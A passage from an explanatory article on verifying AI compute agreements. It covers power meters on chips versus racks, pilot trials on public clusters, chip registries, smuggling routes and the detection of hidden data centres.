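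Installing meters on individual chips would take longer than installing them on racks. If a team needed ten minutes per accelerator, ten teams working eight hours a day would take about 170 working days to equip Meta's data centre. If they metered racks instead, at an hour each, they would take about 30 days. Metering individual accelerators would also require opening the servers.

A rack meter is less precise because it also measures the other equipment, which uses about 21 kilowatts in each of Meta's racks. A verifier who misjudged that power by 5% would be off by about 1 kilowatt, roughly one accelerator in 36, or 3%. That error is small compared with the 41% of a chip's capacity that Kimpson and colleagues hid. More precise meters may not be worth the extra cost until verifiers can convert joules into operations more reliably, although a meter on each chip would still make it harder to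 shift energy between chips.

Other parts of a verification system may take longer to develop than the meters. Baker and colleagues call for research on suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures for servers, but also on better predictions of how efficiently a given job should run and how much power it should draw. A verifier would also need new tests for faked code and data, and small computer clusters that both sides can guard. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version of FlexHEG, the secure processor and enclosure described earlier, would take less than two years to design and test before technicians could add it to existing chips, but they expect the great majority of the methods they survey to need years of research.

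Governments could make up for some of the missing technology by giving inspectors closer access. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews also need little preparation. These measures are more intrusive than a sealed meter and would not measure computation, but a government that wanted an agreement soon would probably have to begin with them.

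### Trials

Baker and colleagues suggest that companies volunteer for pilot programmes, perhaps with government AI institutes. They also suggest that outside teams try to defeat the equipment, possibly in a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency.

Publicly funded computing centres could also host trials. A 2026 proposal would have them publish readings from their chips, labelled with the work the chips were doing, so that researchers can develop and compare verification methods. A public centre that trains open models could provide both a large cluster and the labels. Leading AI companies would probably not publish labels for their own clusters, and individual researchers have few chips. One candidate is Alps, a Swiss computer with more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, which researchers used to train the open model Apertus. The centres could begin with the chips' own readings and later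 add external power meters and network taps to the same machines.

Such a trial could fill some important gaps. A public centre could test Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on jobs that span many servers and measure how often it raises false alarms over months of ordinary work. It could also record the same job with meters at the chip, rack and building to show how much detail each level loses.

Honest readings from volunteers would not show whether the methods work against cheating. The organisers would need to let one team hide training jobs on the cluster while another looked for them, and let a third tamper with the meters. A voluntary scheme also carries a political risk, because companies might send readings that they control, present this as verification and resist anything stricter.

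### Chips without meters

Even a good meter covers only the chips attached to it. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres, and for large collections of chips scattered over many places, as separate from checking known ones.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret buildings. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so there are few places to watch at the start of the supply chain. Inspectors would first use declarations, site visits and factory records to locate all the chips, then make sure none moved without their knowledge. The task is easier if most chips are in a few countries, because fewer governments have to take part.

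No single method is likely to find every missing chip:

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Registered chips that have disappeared | Chips that nobody registered |
| Supply-chain records | Differences between the numbers made, sold and installed | Sales through shell companies, working chips reported as scrapped |
| Location signals | Chips that answer from the wrong place | Chips kept offline, answers sent with a stolen key |
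| Satellite images | Large new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Chips in existing factories or many small sites |
| Inspections | Undeclared chips and cables at the sites visited | Sites that inspectors don't know about |

A small gap in a chip registry could matter more than everything the meters miss. If the registry covered 99% of four million H100s, the 40,000 unregistered chips could perform 10^26 operations in about two months at half their peak speed. 10,000 metered A100s that each hid 41% of their capacity would need two and a half years to do the same. At $30,000 each, the unregistered chips would cost about $1.2 billion, which a state or a large company could afford.

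Smuggling on this scale is plausible. Tom's Hardware reports that authorities believe restricted chips worth billions of dollars have reached Chinese buyers through intermediaries. The non-profit C4ADS found that some purchases went through research initiatives and shell companies, and some shipments passed through other Southeast Asian countries. Each sale may look legitimate in the seller's records, so inspectors would have to check that the chips had arrived and were still there months later.

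A hidden cluster also needs electricity. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 40,000 H100s would draw 56 megawatts. A new building with that supply and the cooling to match might stand out in satellite images. If the chips were split across 40 sites, each site would need only 1.4 megawatts and could fit into an existing industrial building. The operator would then have to train across slow connections and lose speed or quality, as the experiments on distributed training have found. Scher and Thiergart think advances in distributed training may force inspectors to monitor even fairly small data centres.

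People may be the best source of information about a site that appears in no records. A site needs people to buy and install its chips, supply its power and run its training jobs, and any of them might talk to an inspector or a foreign intelligence service. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes fairly simple to set up, but whether the programmes work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.
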